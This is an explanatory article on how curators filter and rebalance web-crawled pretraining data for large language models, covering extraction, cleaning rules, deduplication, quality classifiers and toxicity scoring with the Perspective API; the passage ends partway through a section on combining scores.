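# Filtering and Rebalancing Pretraining Data for Large Language Models, and the Problem of Toxic Text

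## What pretraining data is and what its curators try to control

Pretraining data is the text a large language model learns from in the first and largest stage of its training. Most of it comes from the public web, and the rest from books, scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedias. Developers strip out menus and advertisements, drop spam and duplicates, score the remaining text for quality, and decide how much of each kind of source to include. Many also try to remove toxic text, a loose term for writing that is abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. Filters that raise a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning have improved a great deal, but developers still disagree about how to find toxic text, how much of it to remove, and whether removing it is a good idea.

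### How a model learns from text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, typically words or parts of words. During pretraining it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares that prediction with the token that does come next. Suppose the text runs "the nurse washed her" and the next token is "hands". If the model gave "hands" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Had it given a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all N tokens:

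loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that this average loss falls. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or decency. Learning to complete an insult lowers the loss in the same way as learning to complete a proof, so the choice of text largely determines what the model becomes good at.

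Compute is the total arithmetic that training requires. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or about 10²⁴ operations for a model with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of text. The larger model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) was trained at this scale. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its team at the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code along with the models. Training the larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days were spent on the stages before post-training.

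Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training, a much shorter stage that uses example conversations and feedback, turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions from one base model, an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning first. Developers can therefore try to reduce toxic output either by changing the pretraining data or by training the behaviour away afterwards.

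### From web crawl to training mixture

The usual raw material is the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers web data on a scale that only search companies then had. Common Crawl collects web pages with a crawler and publishes them for free about once a month. The archive holds over 300 billion pages. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the month's release contained 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion from addresses the crawler had never visited before. The other two-thirds were return visits, which are one reason the archive holds so many copies of the same text. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

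A typical pipeline extracts the text from each page, identifies its language, applies simple rules to remove junk, removes duplicates, scores quality, removes toxic text, and sets the proportions of the different sources. Near the end of training, the developers shift the mixture towards selected material. Teams order the filtering steps differently. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, identified the language after applying most of the rules, because that check is slower than counting characters and takes less time when fewer pages remain. Their rules dropped pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were very short or very long, had too few letters, or were very repetitive. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across pages.

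| Point in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and the English-language filter | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the model. Before the last step, classifiers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers within each topic, giving the team 480 bins to sample at different rates. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in the final mixture, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. The rest came from mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia. For the late stage of training, known as midtraining or annealing, the team used a different mixture of 100 billion tokens. Web pages fell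 to about 27%, and synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text took much of their place.

There is a standard practice for deduplicating pretraining data but not for filtering toxic text, where pipelines have little in common. The Olmo 3 team blocked web addresses associated with adult content, and its breakdown of the web-filtering steps lists no toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual open model, describes using a classifier for each language and discarding the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores. The filter in *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, worked on single sentences and tagged about 1% of the data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists a dedicated classifier for "sensitive content".

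### Why curators filter at all

Compute limits how much text a team can use to train a model. Each token takes the same compute whether it comes from a textbook or a page of casino links, and the supply of cleaned text can exceed what the team has the compute to train on. The Olmo 3 pool held 9.3 trillion tokens after cleaning, but the plan allowed for about 6 trillion.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes data selection with one formula. A selection method computes a utility for each piece of text and uses it to decide how many times the text will appear in training. If the only options are 0 and 1, the method is a filter. If larger numbers are allowed, it is a mixing method, which often assigns one number to a whole domain, such as all books or all code. The Olmo 3 team did both when it cut its web text from 8.1 trillion tokens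 to 4.5 trillion and raised its code from 137 billion to 409 billion by using the same files about three times.

Which dataset is best depends on the stated objective, and reducing toxicity is harder to define as an objective than raising benchmark scores. To raise scores, a team can train small models on different versions of the data and keep the version that produces the highest scores. Before it can make a model "less toxic", the team has to decide what counts as toxic, and whether the model should be unable to write such text, able to recognise it, or both.

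### Quality, domain and toxicity

Curators control three properties of a document that are easily confused. Imagine three web pages. One is a fluent, footnoted essay arguing that an ethnic minority should lose the right to vote. Another is a forum post, with no punctuation and half the words misspelt, explaining how the writer stopped a washing machine from leaking. The third is a hospital's page on self-harm, which names methods and injuries so that relatives can recognise the signs.

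A filter that favours well-formed, informative prose will probably keep the essay and remove the washing machine text. A blocklist of violent words removes the hospital page but keeps the essay, which contains no slur. Raising the share of medical text in the mixture makes pages like the hospital's more frequent but doesn't remove the essay. Most people would want to remove the essay and keep the other two, but none of these methods does that on its own. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a tool for cleaning post-training data, advises users with clinical, legal or social-science collections to raise the score below which a text passes automatically, because such writing discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

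Measurements on real corpora also show that toxic text can score high on quality. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) scored two public corpora with a toxicity classifier and with a quality classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. Toxic documents had higher predicted quality than non-toxic ones. Books partly explain this, since they scored high on both scales, and novels combine careful editing with swearing and sex. Biomedical papers, academic writing and code scored low on quality, although most people would see some value in them.

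These scores are not readers' judgments, though. Longpre and colleagues say that "toxic" and "quality" in their study mean only that a document triggered a classifier. *Dolma* objects to the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". The term is too well established to avoid, but "quality" in this sense means that a text resembles chosen reference texts or that another model rated it highly, and either can be true of a vile essay.

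### What counts as toxic, and what Perspective measures

Definitions of toxic text differ from study to study. Longpre and colleagues mean text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening, which includes a good deal of fiction. Hate speech is narrower, since it attacks people over characteristics such as race or religion, and it can be polite. For years the working definition came from the Perspective API, software that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The API scores a text from 0 to 1 using a model trained on comments that human annotators had labeled, drawn from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

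Perspective will stay active until the end of this month, December 31, 2026, and then close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models, so it will continue to influence the literature after it closes.

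Researchers disagree about what the score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) adopts a common interpretation, that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score reflects the model's confidence under that even split, not how many readers would object or how bad the text is.

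The difference is large on the open web. At an even split, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 that the text is toxic. If only one page in a hundred is toxic, and toxic and harmless pages otherwise score as they did in Jigsaw's collection, the odds become 7/3 × 1/99, a probability of about 2%. The annotators' instructions were also looser than the public definition, letting them mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, rather than requiring both. And the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit that matters much more for filtering web pages than for scoring comments.

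To filter data by toxicity score, curators must choose a threshold above which they remove text. Jigsaw's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of C4, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents are toxic, and a filter flags 30 documents, 15 of them toxic. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are toxic, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of toxic documents that the filter flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the curator removes every flagged document, the training data loses 15 harmless documents and keeps 5 toxic ones. A lower threshold would catch some of those 5 but remove more harmless text, and a higher one would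 do the reverse.

The topic classifier in Olmo 3 had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 on "Adult Content". Nearly nine in ten of the pages it labelled as adult were adult, but it gave more than four in ten adult pages another label. High precision is hard to reach when toxic text is rare. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic and a pipeline discards the 5% that score highest for toxicity, as in *Apertus*, then even a perfect ranking gives a precision of 20%, and four of every five deleted documents are harmless.

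### Testing the trained model

Precision and recall measure how well a filter classifies text. To measure the filter's effect on the model, researchers separately test toxic generation, the model's tendency to produce toxic text, and toxicity identification, its ability to recognise toxic text. A model needs this ability to help moderate a forum.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard test of how readily a model generates toxic text. It takes 100,000 English sentences from web pages, a quarter of them from each of four bands of Perspective score, and cuts each sentence in half. The model continues each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores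 0.5 or higher. On prompts that were themselves harmless, OpenAI's GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50, meaning that half of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, is a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some benign, mostly without slurs or swearing. Longpre and colleagues used it to test how well models identify toxic text. They briefly trained each model on labelled examples, then asked it to classify new ones. Researchers can also use the statements as prompts to test whether a model generates toxic text, so interpreting a ToxiGen result requires knowing which test they ran.

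RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective both to select its prompts and to score models' responses, a weakness that ToxiGen's labels do not share. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's underlying model from time to time without announcing versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The problem is worse for a developer who also filters training data with Perspective, because toxic text that it misses enters the corpus and is scored as harmless again when the model repeats it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing text snippets, but once the service closes, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale.

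## Text extraction, cleaning rules and deduplication

The first four steps of the pipeline, from text extraction to deduplication, remove most of the crawl before any model scores pages for quality. The best-known cleaning rules come from C4 (2019), DeepMind's Gopher model (2021), RefinedWeb (2023, used to train the Falcon models) and Hugging Face's FineWeb (2024).

### Getting text out of HTML

Common Crawl publishes the raw HTML of each page in WARC files and a plain-text version in WET files. WET files save work, but they keep many menus and advertisements, so most teams now run their own extractor on the HTML. HTML arranges a page as a tree of nested elements, and an extractor uses the tree to separate an article from its surroundings. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the extractor used for Gopher, which picked out groups of text blocks at the same level of the tree,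 where the paragraphs of a well-made article usually sit.

The choice of extractor affects how well the trained model performs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted text from the same pages in three ways, applied the same rules to each version, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The model trained on WET text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for the Resiliparse extractor and 24.5 for Trafilatura. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, found a similar gap on other tests, with 40.6 for WET and between 44.0 and 44.7 for three dedicated extractors.

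Dedicated extractors differ mostly in speed and in how much text they produce. *FLUX* (2026) compared two of them on 10,000 WARC files. Trafilatura took 47 hours and produced 35.5 billion English tokens, while Resiliparse took under 7 hours and produced 54.6 billion. The model trained on Trafilatura's text scored higher, 0.433 against 0.409, but a team short of text or computing time may still prefer Resiliparse, as Li and colleagues did.

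Later cleaning doesn't fully repair bad extraction. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) applied their filters and deduplication to several older corpora and found that models trained on the results still differed. They attribute these differences partly to flaws in the original extraction.

### Addresses and languages

The RefinedWeb pipeline checks web addresses before it processes any text. It drops pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains and scores the words in each address for signs of pornography, violence or gambling. Common blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites, so the team corrected the lists first.

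The next step is to identify each page's language. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use fastText, a small, fast classifier that works from short runs of characters. RefinedWeb's version was trained on Wikipedia text in 176 languages and scores each page for each language. The pipeline drops pages whose highest score is below 0.65, which usually contain no natural text. C4 used a different tool and kept only pages with a probability of at least 0.99 of being English, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Strict thresholds remove pages that mix languages, and they can remove English written in dialect.

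### The C4 and Gopher rules

C4's rules filter lines first and then pages. C4 keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It also removes lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. It then removes any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a word on a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains the last rule by noting that curly brackets are common in programming languages and rare in prose.

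Gopher's rules are based on measurements of whole pages. DeepMind's team chose them over a classifier trained on Wikipedia or similar "gold" text because such a classifier might remove some dialects from the data.

| What the Gopher rules measure | A page stays if the value is |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word; ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
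| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | at least 80% |
| Stop words, from "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" | at least two |
| Duplicate lines; duplicate paragraphs | at most 30% each |
| Characters in duplicate lines; in duplicate paragraphs | at most 20% each |
| Characters in the most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | at most 20%, 18% or 16% |
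| Characters in repeated phrases of 5 to 10 words | at most 15% for 5 words, falling by one point per word to 10% |

The stop-word rule removes keyword lists that a language classifier accepts as English. The repetition rules exist partly because language models tend to repeat themselves, and repetitive training text may be one cause.

Later teams have disagreed about which rules to keep. *Dolma* found that C4's punctuation rule alone worked better than either the full C4 set or the full Gopher set, so it combined that rule with the Gopher rules and dropped the rest of C4's. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each C4 rule removed and found that the punctuation rule gave the largest single gain but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together removed about 7% and worked better than the punctuation rule alone, so the team kept them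 and dropped the punctuation rule.

*RedPajama* (2024) reports that filtering improved task results but made models worse at predicting text as people write it on the web. Among versions of its own web corpus, the full Gopher rules combined with deduplication gave the best task results. But the model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on Paloma, a test collection that includes ordinary web pages, Reddit, tweets in African American English, and 4chan.

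### How FineWeb chose its rules

Earlier teams mostly wrote rules after looking at bad pages. Penedo and colleagues instead computed more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which had trained a better model than the other. Where the two distributions differed, they set a threshold to cut the range in which the worse version had more pages. For example, pages on which fewer than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens for each candidate and kept three rules, which remove a page if:

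- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens removed);
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.5% removed);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7% removed).

Together they removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point. Removing more text did not reliably help. One rejected candidate, a tighter limit on repeated phrases, deleted 57% of tokens and scored no better than another that deleted 3%.

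All of these choices were based on benchmark scores, and none of the three rules checks whether a page is offensive. According to FineWeb's documentation, a significant number of toxic documents remain in the dataset. Perspective toxicity scores for RefinedWeb were distributed much like those for The Pile, an older corpus that mixes web pages with books and papers.

### One page through the rules

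Suppose an extractor returns these 13 lines from a baking site:

> Home Recipes Contact
> Plain white loaf
> Makes one large loaf
> 500 g strong flour
> 7 g dried yeast
> 10 g fine salt
> 320 ml warm water
> Mix the flour, yeast and salt, then add the water and knead for ten minutes.
> Leave the dough to rise in a warm place for an hour.
> Bake at 220 degrees for half an hour, until the base sounds hollow.
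> Share this recipe
> Share this recipe
> Please enable JavaScript to leave a comment.

| Rule | Value for this page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher: length and mean word length | 79 words, about 4 characters each | passes |
| Gopher: words that contain a letter | 74 of 79, or 94% | passes |
| Gopher: stop words | "the", "and", "to" | passes |
| Gopher: repetition | one line appears twice | passes |
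| C4: line rules | 3 of 13 lines survive | loses the title and ingredients |
| C4: at least five sentences | 3 sentences left | fails |
| FineWeb: lines ending in punctuation | 4 of 13, or 31% | passes |
| FineWeb: characters in duplicated lines | under 10% | passes |
| FineWeb: lines under 30 characters | 9 of 13, or 69% | fails |

C4 and FineWeb both delete this recipe page, although most people would call it useful. The lines listing the ingredients count against it because they are short and have no full stops.

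The same thing happens to other writing that doesn't look like paragraphs of prose. A poem in short, unpunctuated lines fails two of FineWeb's rules. A tide table fails Gopher's requirement that 80% of words contain a letter. C4's bracket rule deletes a programming tutorial for showing one line of JavaScript. FineWeb's documentation advises users to add code from elsewhere because its filters have probably left little. RefinedWeb had to loosen its rules on line length and character ratios when applying them to The Pile, to avoid deleting books and code.

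The thresholds also depend on the language. For its multilingual corpus, *FineWeb2* (2025) kept the limit on duplicated lines fixed but retuned the limits on word length, punctuation and repeated phrases for each language.

### Filtering lines instead of pages

Deleting single lines could remove the menu but keep the bread recipe. RefinedWeb uses a simple rule to cut lines such as navigation buttons and counters ("3 likes"), but it deletes the whole page if the cuts exceed 5% of the page's words. The menu and the two sharing buttons make up 11% of the words on the bread page, so the rule would delete the page if it recognised all three.

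Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, used GPT-4o mini to find such lines by labelling every line in 20,000 FineWeb pages. After some corrections, 86% of the lines counted as clean. The rest fell into eight categories, including spam, contact details and legal notices. The team trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over 10 billion tokens, removing 8% or 25% of the text depending on the threshold. Small GPT-2 models trained on either version matched the unfiltered model's best score in about a third less training time. The evidence is weak, though, because the only test was HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the right ending for a passage, and the models scored only about 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

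The classifier did worst at telling offensive lines from clean ones. It correctly identified 54% of the lines labelled offensive or inappropriate and misclassified 39% as clean. The labels were also doubtful, since GPT-4o mini sometimes marked phrases as mild as "shut up" as toxic.

### Exact, fuzzy and substring deduplication

The simplest form of deduplication computes a hash of each page's text, a number that depends on every character, and keeps one page per hash. This takes little compute, and it made by far the largest deduplication cut in the Olmo 3 pipeline. But two pages that differ only in the date get different hashes, so the method keeps both.

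MinHash finds such near-copies without comparing every pair of pages word by word. Take the sentences "we repair boilers quickly in Leeds" and "we repair boilers quickly in York". Each contains five two-word phrases. They share four of these, and there are six different phrases in total, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. This ratio of shared phrases to all phrases is the Jaccard similarity. To estimate it, MinHash gives every phrase a number from each of several hash functions, and for each function it records only the lowest number in each text:

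| Phrase | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| we repair | 41 | 17 | 88 |
| repair boilers | 12 | 63 | 35 |
| boilers quickly | 77 | 29 | 54 |
| quickly in | 58 | 94 | 21 |
| in Leeds | 30 | 8 | 66 |
| in York | 85 | 46 | 73 |
| **Lowest, Leeds text** | 12 | 8 | 21 |
| **Lowest, York text** | 12 | 17 | 21 |

The lowest numbers match for two of the three hash functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The method works because each of the six phrases is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two texts' lowest numbers match exactly when that phrase is one of the four they share. Three functions happen to give the right answer here, but a reliable estimate needs many more.

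FineWeb uses phrases of five words and 112 hash functions, in 14 buckets of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. For pages with similarity s, the probability of this is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The pipeline then groups the matches, so that if A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, and it keeps one page from each cluster at random. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions, which gives a sharper cut-off at a much higher cost.

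Substring deduplication removes passages that repeat across otherwise different pages, such as a legal notice at the foot of thousands of articles. The program builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by comparing neighbours. RefinedWeb cuts any match longer than 50 tokens.

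The settings of a deduplication algorithm can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues found that MinHash with a suffix array scored within 0.2 points of a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen. Gowtham and colleagues found that two configurations of the Bloom filter differed by 1.4 points.

### When stricter deduplication stops helping

Deduplication reduces memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 produced about a tenth as much memorised text as a model trained on the original, whose memorised passages came mostly from advertisements. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms the reduction but notes that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes catches every copy.

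Deduplication also improves benchmark scores, most of all where a corpus has many duplicates. In the RefinedWeb team's tests on existing corpora, it raised the average score by 2.9 points for a version of the OSCAR web corpus that had not been deduplicated, and by 0.2 for C4, which already had few copies. The team's filtering rules were less dependable and lowered the OSCAR score by 0.4.

The FineWeb team expected deduplicating across all 96 of its Common Crawl releases to work even better. It started with the newest release and worked backwards, deleting from each one any text that also appeared in a later one. This removed up to 90% of the oldest releases and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on them was barely better than one trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated. To find out why, the team took a 2013 release and trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another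 on the deleted 90%, after removing duplicates within that 90%. The model trained on the deleted text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text, and the team later used it as the "worse version" when designing its rules.

Deduplicating each release separately left 20 trillion tokens, which matched RefinedWeb's performance. Four lighter ways of removing copies across releases, such as keeping one page per address, made the results worse. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that a page found in a few dozen releases may be there because it is worth keeping.

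Deduplicating across releases is not always a mistake. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies across their whole collection, then chose how often to repeat text by sampling their topic and quality bins at different rates. The harm from copies may also not show up in small experiments. Even if a 20-trillion-token corpus contains every page 100 times, a random sample of 1 billion tokens will contain almost no repeats.

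### How much text each step leaves

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering becomes unnecessary with enough compute. They measured several filters on the same sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool, the 240 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues extracted from every Common Crawl release before 2023.

| Filter | Tokens kept | Applied |
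|---|---|---|
| English filter | 28.2% | alone |
| Gopher repetition rule | 45.3% | alone |
| Gopher stop-word rule | 50.4% | alone |
| Full RefinedWeb rules | 13% | cumulatively: the three above and similar rules |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | cumulatively: RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier |

The first three filters delete much of the same text. If they removed text independently of one another, together they would keep 6.4%, the product of their shares, but the full RefinedWeb rules, which include all three, keep 13%. A page in Polish, for instance, fails the English filter and will usually fail the stop-word rule as well.

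The final share also depends on sample size. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool, compared with 2.1% in the sample. This may partly be because a small sample contains fewer copies to remove. In the sample, the drop from 13% to 2.1% comes from deduplication and a classifier that keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of the remaining documents.

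## Classifiers that score text quality

The last filter in DCLM-Baseline is a classifier that scores each page and discards those below a threshold. Developers have computed such scores in several ways. An early method measures how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. Later methods compare the page with reference texts, or estimate the rating a large language model would give it.

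### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gives every token of a page a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 on that page. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, used perplexity as a quality score, training a small 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur. These models run fast enough on ordinary processors to score a whole crawl.

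Low perplexity means that a page reads like Wikipedia. The CCNet pipeline divides the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity, called the head, middle and tail. To check the ranking, the team trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, on each part. On an analogy test, the English vectors from the head scored 77.9, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. The team also trained separate versions of BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and on the head. In English, where the two datasets were similar in size, the version trained on the head scored 85.0 on a test of logical inference, compared with 82.8 for the version trained on Wikipedia.

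Some good writing ends up in the tail because its vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues found conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums there, so they let users decide what to delete.

The score also makes the opposite mistake. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, found that a model trained only on good text gives good scores to politely written advertising, such as a page for an online casino. They added a second model, trained on spam and tweets, and combined the two:

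score = 0.7 × z_good − 0.3 × z_bad

Each z is the page's perplexity under one model, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and a lower score is better. They kept the best-scoring 30% of pages and measured what share of the pages rated educational by another classifier were among them. A Wikipedia model found 55% of the educational pages, a model trained on papers and textbooks found 71%, and the two together found 82%. But they trained no language models on the selected text, so the test shows only that one filter agrees with another.

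### Comparing reference text with the raw web

A classifier can learn to distinguish good text from ordinary web text. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 in 2020. According to Penedo and colleagues, its examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes.

GPT-3's pipeline applied no fixed threshold. It kept a page with score s if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s, which works out as

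P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

A larger α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021) uses the same rule with α = 3, so a page that scores 0.95 has an 86% chance of staying and a page that scores 0.05 has a 13% chance. The randomness lets in some pages that look nothing like the reference text. Setting α to 3 kept 24% of the Common Crawl text, compared with 59% for α = 1 and 6% for α = 9.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues used fastText, which averages learned vectors for the words and word pairs in a page and converts the average into a probability. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half random pages from their own version of RefinedWeb. Some of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and the rest from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data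 Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the positive examples are therefore mostly questions and answers, with little encyclopedic or book-like prose.

The DCLM team compared this classifier with other ways of ranking the same pages by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the pages each method selected. Scores are on the 22-task scale, where 0 corresponds to random guessing.

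| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules only | 27.5 |
| PageRank, which favours pages that others link to | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether each page is useful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a small model of Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 |
| Average confidence of the same small model | 29.2 |
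| fastText with OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 30.2 |

The choice of positive examples mattered more than this table might suggest. With 7-billion-parameter models and the top 10% of pages, the instruction and forum examples gave a score of 41.0. A GPT-3-style mixture gave 37.5, Wikipedia alone 35.7 and OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText, 34.7. Looser cut-offs gave lower scores, 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The best cut-off may change with compute, though, and Mohri and colleagues question whether large training runs need a filter at all. Li and colleagues could not fully measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so small differences here may be noise, but the gap of more than five points between their examples and Wikipedia is less likely to be.

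### Learning from a larger model's ratings

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed the model to award points criterion by criterion and to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that highly technical pages such as paper abstracts wouldn't dominate.

Rating all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken a great deal of compute, so the team trained a model that needs less compute to predict the ratings. An embedding model converts each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression converts those into a rating. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of the rated pages and tested it on the other 50,000. Measured against Llama's ratings, it identified pages rated at least 3 with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%. Scoring the whole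 corpus took 6,000 chip-hours, and filtering by score left 1.3 trillion tokens.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The filter also increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel.

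The ratings depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers that NVIDIA developed for its Nemotron-CC corpus. FineWeb-Edu's average rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the NVIDIA averages from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages moved from a rating of 2 or lower to one that passes the usual threshold of 3.

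Some of those higher ratings may be fair, since a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts. But the original ratings were also generous. Human annotators who applied the FineWeb-Edu criteria to 100 pages scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. The researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages could be smaller.

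### Combining several scores

Filters that keep only a tenth of the web leave too little text for the longest training runs. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) combined weaker signals and aimed to keep about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Two of the signals are fastText classifiers, one from DCLM and one that the IBM team trained on synthetic textbooks, stories and articles, plus some web pages that a language model had rated as educational.

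The third signal is a readability formula, which adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. The fourth is the number of tokens per character, which is unusually high or low for many abnormal pages. A page stays if

(either classifier accepts it) AND (its readability OR its token ratio is acceptable)

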